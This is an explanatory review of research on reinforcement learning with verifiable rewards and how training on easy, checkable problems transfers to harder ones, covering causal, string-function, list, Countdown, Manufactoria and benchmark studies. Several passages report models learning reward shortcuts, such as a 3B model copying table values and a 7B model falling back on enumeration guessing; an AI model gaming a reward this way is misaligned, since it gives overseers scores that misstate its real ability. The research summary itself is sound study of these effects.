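The answer is a pair of probabilities, and the verifier accepts an error of up to 0.01. Questions with more relevant variables are harder because the model has to sum over their possible values.

Lu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on questions of mixed difficulty. The table shows percentage accuracy on intervention questions by number of relevant variables.

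| Model | 1–2 variables | 3–4 variables | 5–10 variables | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 24.3 | 10.4 | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| 3B, after RLVR | 89.8 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 50.0 |
| 7B, before | 61.5 | 52.0 | 16.1 | 51.0 |
| 7B, after RLVR | 99.9 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 90.4 |
| 32B, before | 99.9 | 91.9 | 52.0 | 89.4 |
| 32B, after RLVR | 100.0 | 99.4 | 85.6 | 97.4 |

The 3-billion-parameter model's overall score tripled, but the entire gain came from the simplest questions. On questions with three or four relevant variables, it did slightly worse than before. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to write the answer without reasoning, gave a higher overall score than RLVR, 56.4%. For the two larger models, RLVR did far better than supervised fine-tuning, which reached only 58.2% and 69.8%.

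One of the 3B model's answers from before training helps explain this. The question asked for the probabilities of the variable v2 after someone sets v8 to 1. In that network, v2 depends only on v8, and the table gives v2 a 97% chance of being 0 when v8 is 1, so the answer, 0.97 and 0.03, can be read from the table. The model instead wrote a long calculation, with mistakes in both the formula and the arithmetic, and answered 0.33 and 0.31, which don't add up to 1.

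Calculating is a poor way for the 3B model to earn rewards because its calculations are so unreliable. Copying a number from the table gives the right answer to many of the simplest questions, so RLVR reinforces copying. In one sample of 80 questions, the share of the model's answers with no explicit summing rose from 36% to 80% after training. The model had learned to skip the calculation that the harder questions require. The larger models calculated correctly often enough for training to reinforce calculating. After training, they made fewer errors in their derivations and more often summed over one or two variables at a time, which avoids long formulas.

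Models with similar starting success rates responded differently to RLVR, so the results don't support a simple minimum rate above which it helps. On association questions of medium difficulty, the 7B model rose from 11.1% to 40.7%. On intervention questions of medium difficulty, the 3B model fell from 10.4% to 8.6%. The dead zone can't explain the difference, because each group had 32 attempts, and at a 10% success rate about 97% of groups would contain a correct answer if the questions were equally hard.

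A success rate counts lucky guesses as well as sound calculations. A blind guess would fall within the permitted error about 3% of the time, and a plausible number copied from the table would do so somewhat more often. If most of the 3B model's correct answers were such guesses, its rewards reinforced guessing. Pass@k doesn't measure how often the model succeeds by a method that also works on harder problems, which seems to be the rate that matters.

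Results on counterfactual questions support the same conclusion. The standard method for answering them uses two copies of the network, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. RLVR can only reinforce methods that appear among a model's attempts, and Lu and colleagues saw no model try this one in the answers they reviewed, before or after training. Even the 32B model improved only from 11.0% to 16.4%, and describing the method in the prompt made little difference.

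When a model can't earn any reward on a problem, a developer can sometimes make the problem easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems in easier forms and adjusts the difficulty as the model improves. In its experiments, up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. The method still requires a checkable answer to every problem.

Lu and colleagues also tested transfer to questions without rewards. In their setup, association questions are usually harder than intervention questions, because the model has to work backwards from an observation to its likely causes. Training on intervention questions alone raised the 7B model's accuracy on association questions from 18.6% to 39.7%, while training on association questions directly raised it to 57.4%. Training on the easier questions gave 54% of the gain from direct training. The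 share was 80% for the 32B model and about 90% for the 3B model, but the 3B model gained little from direct training, which raised its accuracy only to 26.3%.

### Falling back on guessing

The 3B model never learned a good method for the causal questions. A model can also learn a good method, use it reliably on problems like those it trained on, and then drop it on harder ones. Pang and Wang (2026) call this reasoning-strategy collapse in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. In their task, the model sees an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find several inputs that produce that output. The verifier checks each proposed input by running the function on it.

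One function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, pairing the last digit with the first. The three-digit input abc therefore gives |a − b|, |b − c|, |c − a|. For example, the model might be given the output 235 and have to find two inputs that produce it.

Solving this by derivation means working from the equations:

1. The first two digits differ by 2, and the second and third differ by 3.
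2. The first and third differ by 5, so the digits must rise twice or fall twice. If they rose once and fell once, the first and third would differ by only 1.
3. Rising from 0 gives 025, and rising from 1 gives 136. Both are correct.

Solving it by enumeration means guessing whole inputs and running the function on each one. The input 000 gives 000, 001 gives 011, and 002 gives 022. A model that counts upward finds 025 on its 26th guess and 136 on its 137th. This is slow but possible with three digits. With ten digits there are ten billion strings, and the model reaches its length limit long before trying them all.

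Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions, using problems that had outputs of four to six digits and required two solutions. The model scored about 90% on six new functions of the same kind and used derivation in 85% of its answers. They then made the problems harder in four ways: requiring three to six solutions, using outputs of six to ten digits, combining these two changes, and using functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

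The model still scored above 80% when it only had to find more solutions. On the other three tests it used derivation less than half the time, and on the functions that change the length its accuracy fell to 6%. In most of its failures, it went through combinations of digits in a loop until it reached the limit on the length of its answer. (A second language model sorted the answers into derivation and enumeration, and it agreed with human labels on 96 of 100.)

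This failure differs from those in the causal questions. The model had the right method and earned its rewards by using it, but the method didn't carry over to harder problems.

### Training on functions with one solution

Pang and Wang remedied this by training another copy of the model on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems whose functions have exactly one solution. One such function reverses the input and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. If the output is 482, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 371, and reversing that gives the input, 173. The remedy is a little surprising because these problems are no harder than the original ones, and they resemble the final test less, since they require one answer instead of several.

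On the functions that change the length, the mixed training raised accuracy from 6% to 25% in the main run. Over three runs, average accuracy rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, and the share of answers that used derivation rose from 48% to 93%. Adding the same number of extra functions with many solutions had no such effect, so greater variety in the training set doesn't explain the improvement.

Pang and Wang explain it by how much information each reasoning step provides. In the three-digit example, 10 of the 1,000 possible inputs are correct, so finding one takes log₂(1,000/10), or about 6.6 bits of information. The first equation cuts the possibilities from 1,000 to 160, which provides 2.6 bits. The second leaves 24 (2.7 bits), and the third leaves the 10 solutions (1.3 bits). A wrong first guess rules out only one of the 1,000 inputs and provides about 0.0014 bits.

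The verifier doesn't see any of these steps, since it checks only the answer. Even so, training on the final reward favours the informative ones. Let p_t be the probability that the model will end with a correct answer, given what it has written after t tokens. The reward R is 1 or 0, and when the answer is complete p_T equals R. The changes along the way therefore add up to

R − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_T − p_(T−1))

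Pang and Wang prove that, on average, each token gets credit equal to the change it makes in p. A line that rules out most wrong answers raises p a lot, so it gets a lot of credit. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but with large groups its average update points in the same direction as an update that uses per-token credit.

The gap between the two methods is wider when a function has only one solution. A blind guess at a six-digit input is right once in a million tries, so enumeration receives almost no reward. When many inputs are correct, guessing succeeds more often, so training discourages it less.

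Two further experiments support this account. Pang and Wang lowered the limit on answer length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, and in a separate run they added restrictions on which digits the solution could contain. Both changes make guessing less rewarding, and both led the model to derive answers more often on the harder tests. Neither worked as well as the mixed training on the functions that change the length.

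This account explains why training favours derivation better than it explains why the first model gave it up. That model had already learned to derive on its training problems, where derivation earned more reward. One clue comes from a simple classifier that Pang and Wang trained on each model's internal activations to predict which method the model would use. The classifier beat chance for the first model before that model had written any reasoning, but for the model with mixed training it did so only after the part of the answer that analyses the function. This suggests that the first model often committed to a method before working out what the problem required.

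Using the right method is also not enough. In the main run, the model with mixed training used derivation in 92% of its answers on the length-changing functions but scored only 25%. A third model, trained on three one-solution problems for every original one, had less practice at finding several solutions. It used derivation even more often but was less accurate overall. Pang and Wang examined 128 harder problems on which their models disagreed and found that errors in carrying out the method rose from 24% with the equal mixture to 33% with the three-to-one mixture.

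Both of the main models scored 91–92% in the training range, so a developer who could check only easy problems could not have told from those scores that one was about four times as accurate as the other on the hardest test. Reading the models' reasoning on hard problems would have helped, since a developer can tell derivation from guessing without knowing the answers. But it would also have favoured the model trained on the three-to-one mixture, which scored lower even though it derived its answers more often.

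### Larger problems and new notation

In practice, harder problems are often larger than easy ones and also look different. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Lin, Hofmann and colleagues study these two changes separately, using planning problems where the answer is the shortest possible time to finish a job.

One job is mowing a lawn. Getting the mower out takes 5 minutes, checking the fuel 5, checking the parts 15, starting the mower 5 and mowing 60. The two checks can happen at the same time, so the shortest time is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes. Lin and colleagues wrote each problem in ordinary English, as a graph of which steps come before which, and as code with its input. Finding the longest path through the steps solves all three versions.

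In the experiment on size, models trained only on the smaller problems, with the notation kept fixed. Every training method except supervised fine-tuning on answers without reasoning improved accuracy on larger problems, and GRPO improved it most. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

Transferring to a different notation was much harder. Models trained on graphs or code became good at that version but usually gained little or nothing on the same problems in English, and some got worse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on graphs tended to add up the times of all the steps in the English version, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn. It could find the longest path in a graph but didn't use that method on the English problem, which also required it. Larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

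Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by training on graphs first and then on English. The table shows the 1.5B model's accuracy in percent on the English problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English only, 80 steps | 69.8 |
| Graphs for 40 steps, then English for 40 | 78.2 |
| English for 40 steps, then graphs for 40 | 43.1 |
| Graphs and English mixed | 38.2 |

Training on graph problems helped, even though it replaced half of the practice on English problems. But the second stage used English problems with answers, so both stages of this curriculum relied on checkable answers. Without a verifier for the English problems, the developer could have run only the first stage, which on its own did little to improve performance on them.

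Order mattered a great deal here, unlike in the arithmetic stories of Mordig and colleagues. This may be partly because training on graphs last moved the model away from the test's notation. That can't explain why the mixture did poorly, which Lin and colleagues attribute to interference between two tasks learned at once. The first stage also has to be a task the model learns quickly. Starting with code gave 38.2%, worse than the 53.8% from 40 steps of English alone.

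Comparing the causal questions with the planning problems suggests that a change in how problems look limits transfer more than a change in the reasoning they need. On the causal questions, the 7B and 32B models carried over more than half of the possible gain to a harder type of question, whose networks and tables looked the same as in training. The planning problems needed no new reasoning, but most of the gain didn't transfer because they looked different. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a model will recognise a familiar problem when it is presented differently.

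### From synthetic tasks to real ones

Synthetic tasks reduce pretraining leakage, because a language model can't have memorised the answer to a story that a program has just generated. When Llama-3.2-3B improves from 44% to 87% on new problems, the gain must come from better use of a familiar method, adding and subtracting in sequence.

The main limit of these tasks is that the same procedure solves both the small and the large problems, so success shows that a model can apply a known procedure more reliably or for longer. A difficult problem in mathematics or research may require an idea that no easier problem needs, or a combination of skills that the model has only practised separately.

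Failures on synthetic tasks are easier to generalise from, at least as warnings. Pang and Wang showed with one model that a high score on checked problems, even when earned with a sound method, doesn't guarantee that the method will hold up on harder ones. Their study doesn't establish how often this happens. They chose a model for which the task was at the edge of its abilities. They left a Llama model with 8 billion parameters out of the main study because it reached only 27.1% in the training range, and Qwen3-4B because it reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that finds the training problems easy would also fall back on guessing.

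They also tested their two main models on six sets of real mathematics problems, without further training. The original model averaged 35.1%, the one that collapsed into guessing 35.9%, and the one with mixed training 39.8%. The last figure is encouraging, but some of the sets are very small. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, of which the original model solved one, the guessing model none, and the model with mixed training three.

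## Combining skills and finding new solution methods

A developer may have a verifier for each part of a job but none for the whole. The developer can then train the model only on the parts, which helps with the whole job only if the model can combine the skills it learned.

### Practising the parts separately

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested this with mathematics problems that a program generates from 40 templates, each built around one method. One training task is to find the highest common factor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961. Another is to find the roots of a polynomial, usually by factorising it. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

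f(x) = x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and g(x) = x⁴ − 3x² − 4

Factorising gives f(x) = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and g(x) = (x² + 1)(x² − 4). The remaining factors, x³ − 1 and x² − 4, have no common factor, so the answer is x² + 1. Someone who can do both training tasks has most of the skills this problem needs, but still has to see that common factors work the same way for polynomials.

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on problems that used the two skills separately, and its accuracy on the combined problems did not improve. Most other pairs gave similar results. Accuracy on a task about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%, but gains on combined problems were typically 6 points or less. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when the researchers replaced one of the skills in training with a neighbouring one.

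These combinations take some insight, so the failures might have little to do with combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses purely mechanical tasks. One problem starts with the list [94, 89, 79, 60, 41, 48], with positions numbered from 0. The model has to delete position 4, delete position 4 again, insert 33 at position 1, insert 26 at position 4, delete position 3 and delete position 0. The answer is [33, 89, 26, 60]. Each operation is trivial, but the model has to keep track of the list as it changes.

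One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on whole sequences, for the same number of training steps. The copy trained on single operations improved only slightly on sequences of insertions, and hardly at all on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. In the hardest task, the model repeatedly splits a list in half and then merges summaries of the pieces. Every copy was nearly perfect on the individual operations in this task, but the score of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the lists grew. The copy trained on whole sequences did much better on all three tasks, and it did about as well as the other copy on single operations. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on mixed insertions and deletions, as did Qwen3-4B in a small experiment on calling software tools.

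He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound:

P(wrong final answer) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations, and C measures how badly the single-operation training covers the situations that come up inside a sequence. Each situation has a ratio, which is the expected number of times it comes up in a sequence divided by its share of the training, and C is the largest of these ratios. For a sequence of 20 steps, C is at least 20, so with an error rate of 1%, the best the bound can guarantee is that no more than 20% of the final answers are wrong. If a situation comes up once per sequence but makes up only 1% of the training, C is at least 100, and the bound guarantees nothing at that error rate.

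This is the same kind of argument that Rajaraman and colleagues used for calculations made of identical blocks, except that the formula now includes the coverage problem. Splitting and merging also means that several steps are sometimes ready at once, and the model has to choose between them. Single operations never involve this choice, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee that the model will choose correctly.

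Transfer in the other direction is easier. If a mistake in the first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets most sequences right must also get most first steps right.

### Practising small combinations

Developers might be able to check small combinations even if they can't check large ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with 25 functions that change a string, for example by reordering or filtering its characters. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so the model can't guess what they do from their names.

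The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, they gave it the definition of each function and had it work out examples. They then removed the definitions from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce its own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning. This made it memorise what each function does. In the second stage, they trained it with GRPO on some of the functions. They then tested it on the others.

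When the second stage contained only single functions, the model solved about 90% of those problems. If it had applied each function in a nested pair equally reliably, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%. It solved almost none of the problems with three or more functions.

Training on pairs worked much better. Accuracy reached 64% on pairs of functions that the model had not practised in that stage. It also rose from 5% to around 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although the model was never rewarded on problems that long. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on pairs and never passed 2.6% on problems with three functions.

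Some of the skill also carried over to the number game Countdown. After training on string pairs, a model that already knew the basic Countdown operations solved 35% of problems that combine three of them, without having practiced any combined Countdown problems.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that *OMEGA* found so little transfer because its training did not reward combining skills. Their own run on single functions, which failed in much the same way, and the results on lists both support this explanation. The positive and negative findings mostly come from different training sets. Training on individual skills transfers poorly to combinations, while training on small combinations transfers fairly well to larger ones of the same kind.

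*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to competition mathematics. Like the chained school questions of Motwani and colleagues, its problems use the answer to one question as an input to the next. In one example, X is the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The problem states that Y is 6 less than X, so Y is 1, and the model has to simplify an expression that contains Y. A language model builds and checks these chains, and the answer to the last question is the answer to the whole problem.

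The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of four sizes of Qwen3 on four sets of unchained competition problems. The largest model has 30 billion parameters.

| Training | 4B | 8B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MATH problems | 16.6 | 19.1 | 25.7 | 15.5 |
| Chained pairs, same number of problems | 18.8 | 21.6 | 30.4 | 30.1 |
| Chained pairs, full set | 20.2 | 23.9 | 31.8 | 29.8 |
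| Single problems, then pairs | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Single problems, then pairs, then triples | 26.3 | – | – | – |

Chained pairs added 2 to 6 points for the three smaller models. The largest model's score nearly doubled, but its baseline was lower than the 4B model's, which suggests that the baseline run went badly and exaggerated the gain. The staged curriculum gave the 4B model its best result, though some of that gain may come from longer training.

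The models may not have gained from learning to combine skills. As the 4B model trained on the original problems, the share of them it solved on every attempt passed 50% within 50 steps and levelled off at around 75%. Those problems no longer provided any training signal. Chaining problems together makes them harder, so it would help even if the model learned nothing about combining skills.

Xu and colleagues also found a result that goes against the rule about separate practice. Further reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.3 points on a set of single problems and by 6.6 points on chained versions. If a chain only required two independent successes, a gain of 2.3 points on each half would add at most about 4.6 points. Ordinary training therefore seems to have helped a little with the chaining itself, perhaps because a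 competition problem already has several dependent steps, unlike a single insertion into a list.

### Where the first combinations come from

Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions without seeing a worked example of a combination. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got the opposite result in *Select and Improve*. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and every problem renames the numbers so that the model can't rely on familiar sums. In one two-part problem, written here with ordinary numbers, an unknown number times 5 gives 5, so it is 1. Adding that answer to a second unknown gives 1, so the second unknown is 0.

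Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions. One copy's examples included two-part problems, while the other saw only single-part problems. Both then trained with GRPO on problems of three to five parts. The copy that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, but the other didn't improve at all, even though it had the skills for each part. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens a model's ability to combine skills but doesn't create it, and they note that this is in tension with the results on string functions.

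These results may conflict largely because the reinforcement learning started with problems of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of functions, and before that training their model already solved about 5% of problems with three functions. The second copy in *Select and Improve* started with problems of three to five parts. If it almost never solved one, it was in an ordinary dead zone, and its failure wouldn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to combine skills. Training the second copy on two-part problems first would help settle this.

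On this reading, a model must sometimes combine skills successfully before reinforcement learning can build on those successes, and worked examples are only one way to make that possible. Pretraining may have done so for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had probably seen many nested function calls in computer code. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) also supports this reading. In its experiments, pretraining on the basic operations alone was not enough for combined strategies to emerge later. The pretraining also had to organise those operations into procedures, which reinforcement learning then made more reliable.

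### Which combinations a model learns first

Two problems that combine the same number of skills can differ a lot in difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this with Countdown. A solution can be drawn as a tree, with the last operation at the top and the calculations that feed into it below. With four numbers, the top operation can join two pairs, as in (A + B) × (C − D), which makes a balanced tree. It can also join a group of three to a single number, which makes the tree left-heavy if the group comes first and right-heavy if it comes last.

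Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. They learned balanced trees first, then left-heavy ones, and right-heavy ones last. The table shows the percentage of solutions of each shape that were correct on four-number puzzles.

| Top operation and shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, balanced | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81 | 78 | 84 |
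| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73 | 76 | 86 |
| Division, balanced | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Division, left-heavy | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Division, right-heavy | 61 | 76 | 80 |

Park and colleagues think right-heavy trees are hard because a language model writes from left to right. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but the model has to write "8 ÷" before the calculation that makes this a sensible start. The gap was widest in the smallest model and had disappeared for subtraction in the largest. Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of learning, so the order depends on the training method as well as the puzzles.

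The models also did well on longer puzzles, even though they received no rewards for solving them. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, they solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number ones at least once.

In another run, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions. The 1.5B model still learned to use these patterns correctly. Before training, it could write them but almost never used them to solve a puzzle. Because a Countdown puzzle may have several solutions, the model could occasionally have earned a reward during training by using a removed pattern, even though no training puzzle was built on one.

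Formal mathematics shows a hint of the same preference. Park and colleagues looked at proofs that split into two parts and compared the supervised training data of a 32-billion-parameter theorem prover with the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of the training data and 29% of the model's output. If the unchecked problems have more difficult shapes than the checked ones, a developer who counts only steps could therefore overestimate how far training will carry over.

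### Problems that need a different method

In a combined problem, the model at least knows the parts. *OMEGA* also includes problems that look like the training problems but need another method. A typical training problem asks for the roots of −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240. The standard method is to list the possible rational roots and try them, which gives 5, 3 and −4/9. The test problem is to solve

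x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

None of the possible rational roots works. The trick is to substitute x = t − 2/t, which cancels most terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in t⁵ whose solutions, 8 and −4, both give the same real root, x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196.

Training on the standard problems left accuracy on such tests at or near zero in most settings. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from test problems simple enough for the familiar method to work. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the kind that needs a new approach. The model had apparently learned to use the familiar method on problems where it had previously used a better one.

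*Select and Improve* tests more cleanly whether rewards lead a model to a new method, because the researchers controlled which methods the model had seen. In some problems, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. The natural method is to work forward through the list. In others, the model is given the result and must find the starting number, which is easier to do by working backward and undoing each operation. The researchers trained three groups of models on worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. The solutions used only the forward method for one group, only the backward method for another, and a mixture for the third. The table shows each group's accuracy in percent on problems of six to nine steps.

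| Methods in the worked solutions | Before GRPO | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The models that knew only the forward method never learned the backward one, even with rewards on the long problems. Their accuracy at finding the starting number went from 10.7% to 11.0%, compared with 9% for guessing randomly among 11 numbers. The models that had seen both methods quickly learned which to use for each type of problem.

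The middle column shows the partly checked case, where results are poor. GRPO on short problems slightly harmed the models with one method. It helped those with both, but gave them only about 27% of the gain from training on long problems. Most of this improvement was in finding the result, where accuracy rose from 64% to 92%. Accuracy at finding the starting number rose only from 27% to 32%, compared with 94% after training on long problems. Training on short problems taught the models which method to choose, but didn't make the backward method reliable over more steps.

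Mordig and colleagues found much better transfer from short arithmetic stories to long ones, probably in part because their models still made mistakes on the short stories and could learn from them. By contrast, after supervised fine-tuning, the models in *Select and Improve* were already close to 100% on short problems that suited their method, so nearly every group of attempts was entirely correct and provided no training signal. A model that already solves the easy problems may therefore learn nothing from them, even if it still fails at the hard ones.

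### From no successes to nearly all

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that went from no successes to nearly complete mastery, though some researchers doubt that RLVR can add any ability a model lacked.

The task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks, and the model has to write a program that accepts some tapes and rejects the others. Programs use two kinds of instruction. One removes the mark at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a route that depends on the mark's colour, and the other adds a mark at the end. The researchers invented the programming language and the puzzles, so neither could have been in the pretraining data. In the main experiment, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

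Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Its chance of success may not have been exactly zero, since a model with a success rate of one in 20,000 would still have about even odds of failing all 12,800 attempts. The difference between zero and such a low rate hardly matters in practice, because GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only fully correct programs.

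The researchers then used a denser reward. The verifier runs each program on a set of test tapes, so it can also reward the fraction of tapes that a program handles correctly. A program that passes six of ten tests receives 0.6, and the model can learn from the differences between wrong programs. With this reward alone, progress stalled after about 100 steps, and fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, because a program can pass many tests without containing the right idea.

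At that point Sun, Cao and colleagues switched back to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved essentially all of the puzzles. Even during the plateau, the model now had some correct programs to learn from. Each step involved 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5% would have produced about four correct programs per step.

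The researchers call the jump "grokking", a word that originally described small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later begin to generalise. Here, the training reward itself jumps. A flat reward curve therefore doesn't prove that a model can't learn a task, although a developer has no obvious way to tell how long to wait.

Easier puzzles could replace the denser reward, but only if they were the right kind. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, and another practised reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them with a threshold. Although the two sets were about equally difficult, the copy that practised patterns went on to master the target puzzles, while the other stayed at a low success rate. The pattern puzzles shared a method with the target puzzles, a similarity that difficulty ratings don't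 measure.

Neither the denser reward nor the curriculum can be used on problems that nobody can check, because the denser reward requires even more from the verifier than an ordinary reward does, and the curriculum ended with rewards on the target puzzles. The denser reward also fails on some checkable puzzles. On a harder Manufactoria family, the model passed a few more tests and then stopped improving without writing any correct programs.

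### How far the learned programs transfer

The same study also tested the model on problems without rewards. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers, and the verifier compared the predicted positions with those from a physics engine. Training used 6,000 problems at the most basic level, from six families, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating box. Success on the training problems again jumped suddenly, to about 70% near step 200.

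| Test problems | Programs fully correct after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | near zero |

The success with combined complications is surprising after the failures with lists and polynomials. After practising moving boxes and gravity separately, the model went from solving almost no problems with both to solving 60–70% of them. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that code makes combining skills easier, because a programmer can often put two pieces of a simulation together without a new idea. Code also helps because the computer runs it. The model only had to write the rules correctly, and more collisions didn't give it more chances to make a mistake. In the list problems, it had to carry out every step itself, and one slip spoiled the answer.

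The problems with new kinds of motion include starting positions from which a ball repeats the same path forever. A fully correct simulator should handle these cases too, so the failures may partly come from small errors in the programs that the ordinary tests didn't catch.

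## Ordinary question sets split by difficulty

Most questions people ask language models don't come from a generator with a difficulty setting, so to study transfer on exam questions or trivia, researchers sort an existing set by difficulty, train a model on one part and test it on another. The results depend a good deal on how they sort the questions.

### School questions and college exams

The best-known positive result comes from Hase and colleagues, who tested how well a model answers hard questions when it has only seen answers to easy ones. They used four collections:

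- ARC, multiple-choice science questions from American schools, grades 3 to 8
- high-school and college questions in mathematics and science from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam
- StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts
- GSM8K

Their main measures of difficulty were human ones. An easy GSM8K problem, for example, takes two or three steps, and a hard one takes six to eleven. They also used question length, answer length and the errors of smaller language models.

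The main model was Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The main experiment was training only in a loose sense, because the model saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt and its parameters didn't change. Hase and colleagues also tried light fine-tuning on 160 questions. The results were similar, except that transfer on GSM8K looked weaker.

They measured transfer with the floor and ceiling described earlier:

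share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is a model's accuracy on hard questions when it is given easy examples, hard examples or no examples. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B with examples in the prompt.

| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Share recovered | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | Experts' rating | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Type of thinking required | 100% | ±20 |
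| MMLU | High school or college | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 |

The paper's main claim is that easy examples recover 70–100% of the gain. The result for ARC by school grade is fairly firm, but the error margins on the last three rows are very wide. The StrategyQA interval runs from −21% to 165%, which includes both no transfer and complete transfer. The margins are wide partly because there was often little gain to recover. Even examples of mixed difficulty raised the model's overall accuracy only from 86% to 92% on ARC and from 48% to 57% on MMLU, and dividing by a small gain magnifies any error.

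The gap was much larger on GSM8K, where the model solved 4.8% of the problems without examples and 56.2% with eight worked solutions of mixed difficulty. Eight solutions can't teach a model arithmetic, so they must mostly have got it to use skills it already had. Hase and colleagues interpret their results this way too, but they say the examples did more than teach the format of an answer. When they used trivially simple questions in the right format for MMLU and StrategyQA, accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples. They didn't report this check for GSM8K, where I most expect format to matter.

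Transfer also weakened as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain and third-grade examples 57%. Recovering 57% is still a lot for third-grade science, though Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

Hard questions also cost more to label, and experts get more of them wrong. In a simulation with MMLU, training on easy questions gave better results on hard ones than training on hard questions did, once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A developer may therefore do better with easy problems that have reliable labels, even when the hard ones can be checked to some extent.

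### Difficulty for people and for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked questions by how well language models had answered them rather than by human opinion. The results came from a public leaderboard and covered between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets.

To turn these results into difficulty scores, they used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each test-taker j an ability θ_j and each question i a difficulty β_i:

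P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

When a language model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. A model with ability 3 has a 95% chance on the first question and a 50% chance on the second. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded answers. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by difficulty gives essentially the same order as ranking them by how many models got them wrong.

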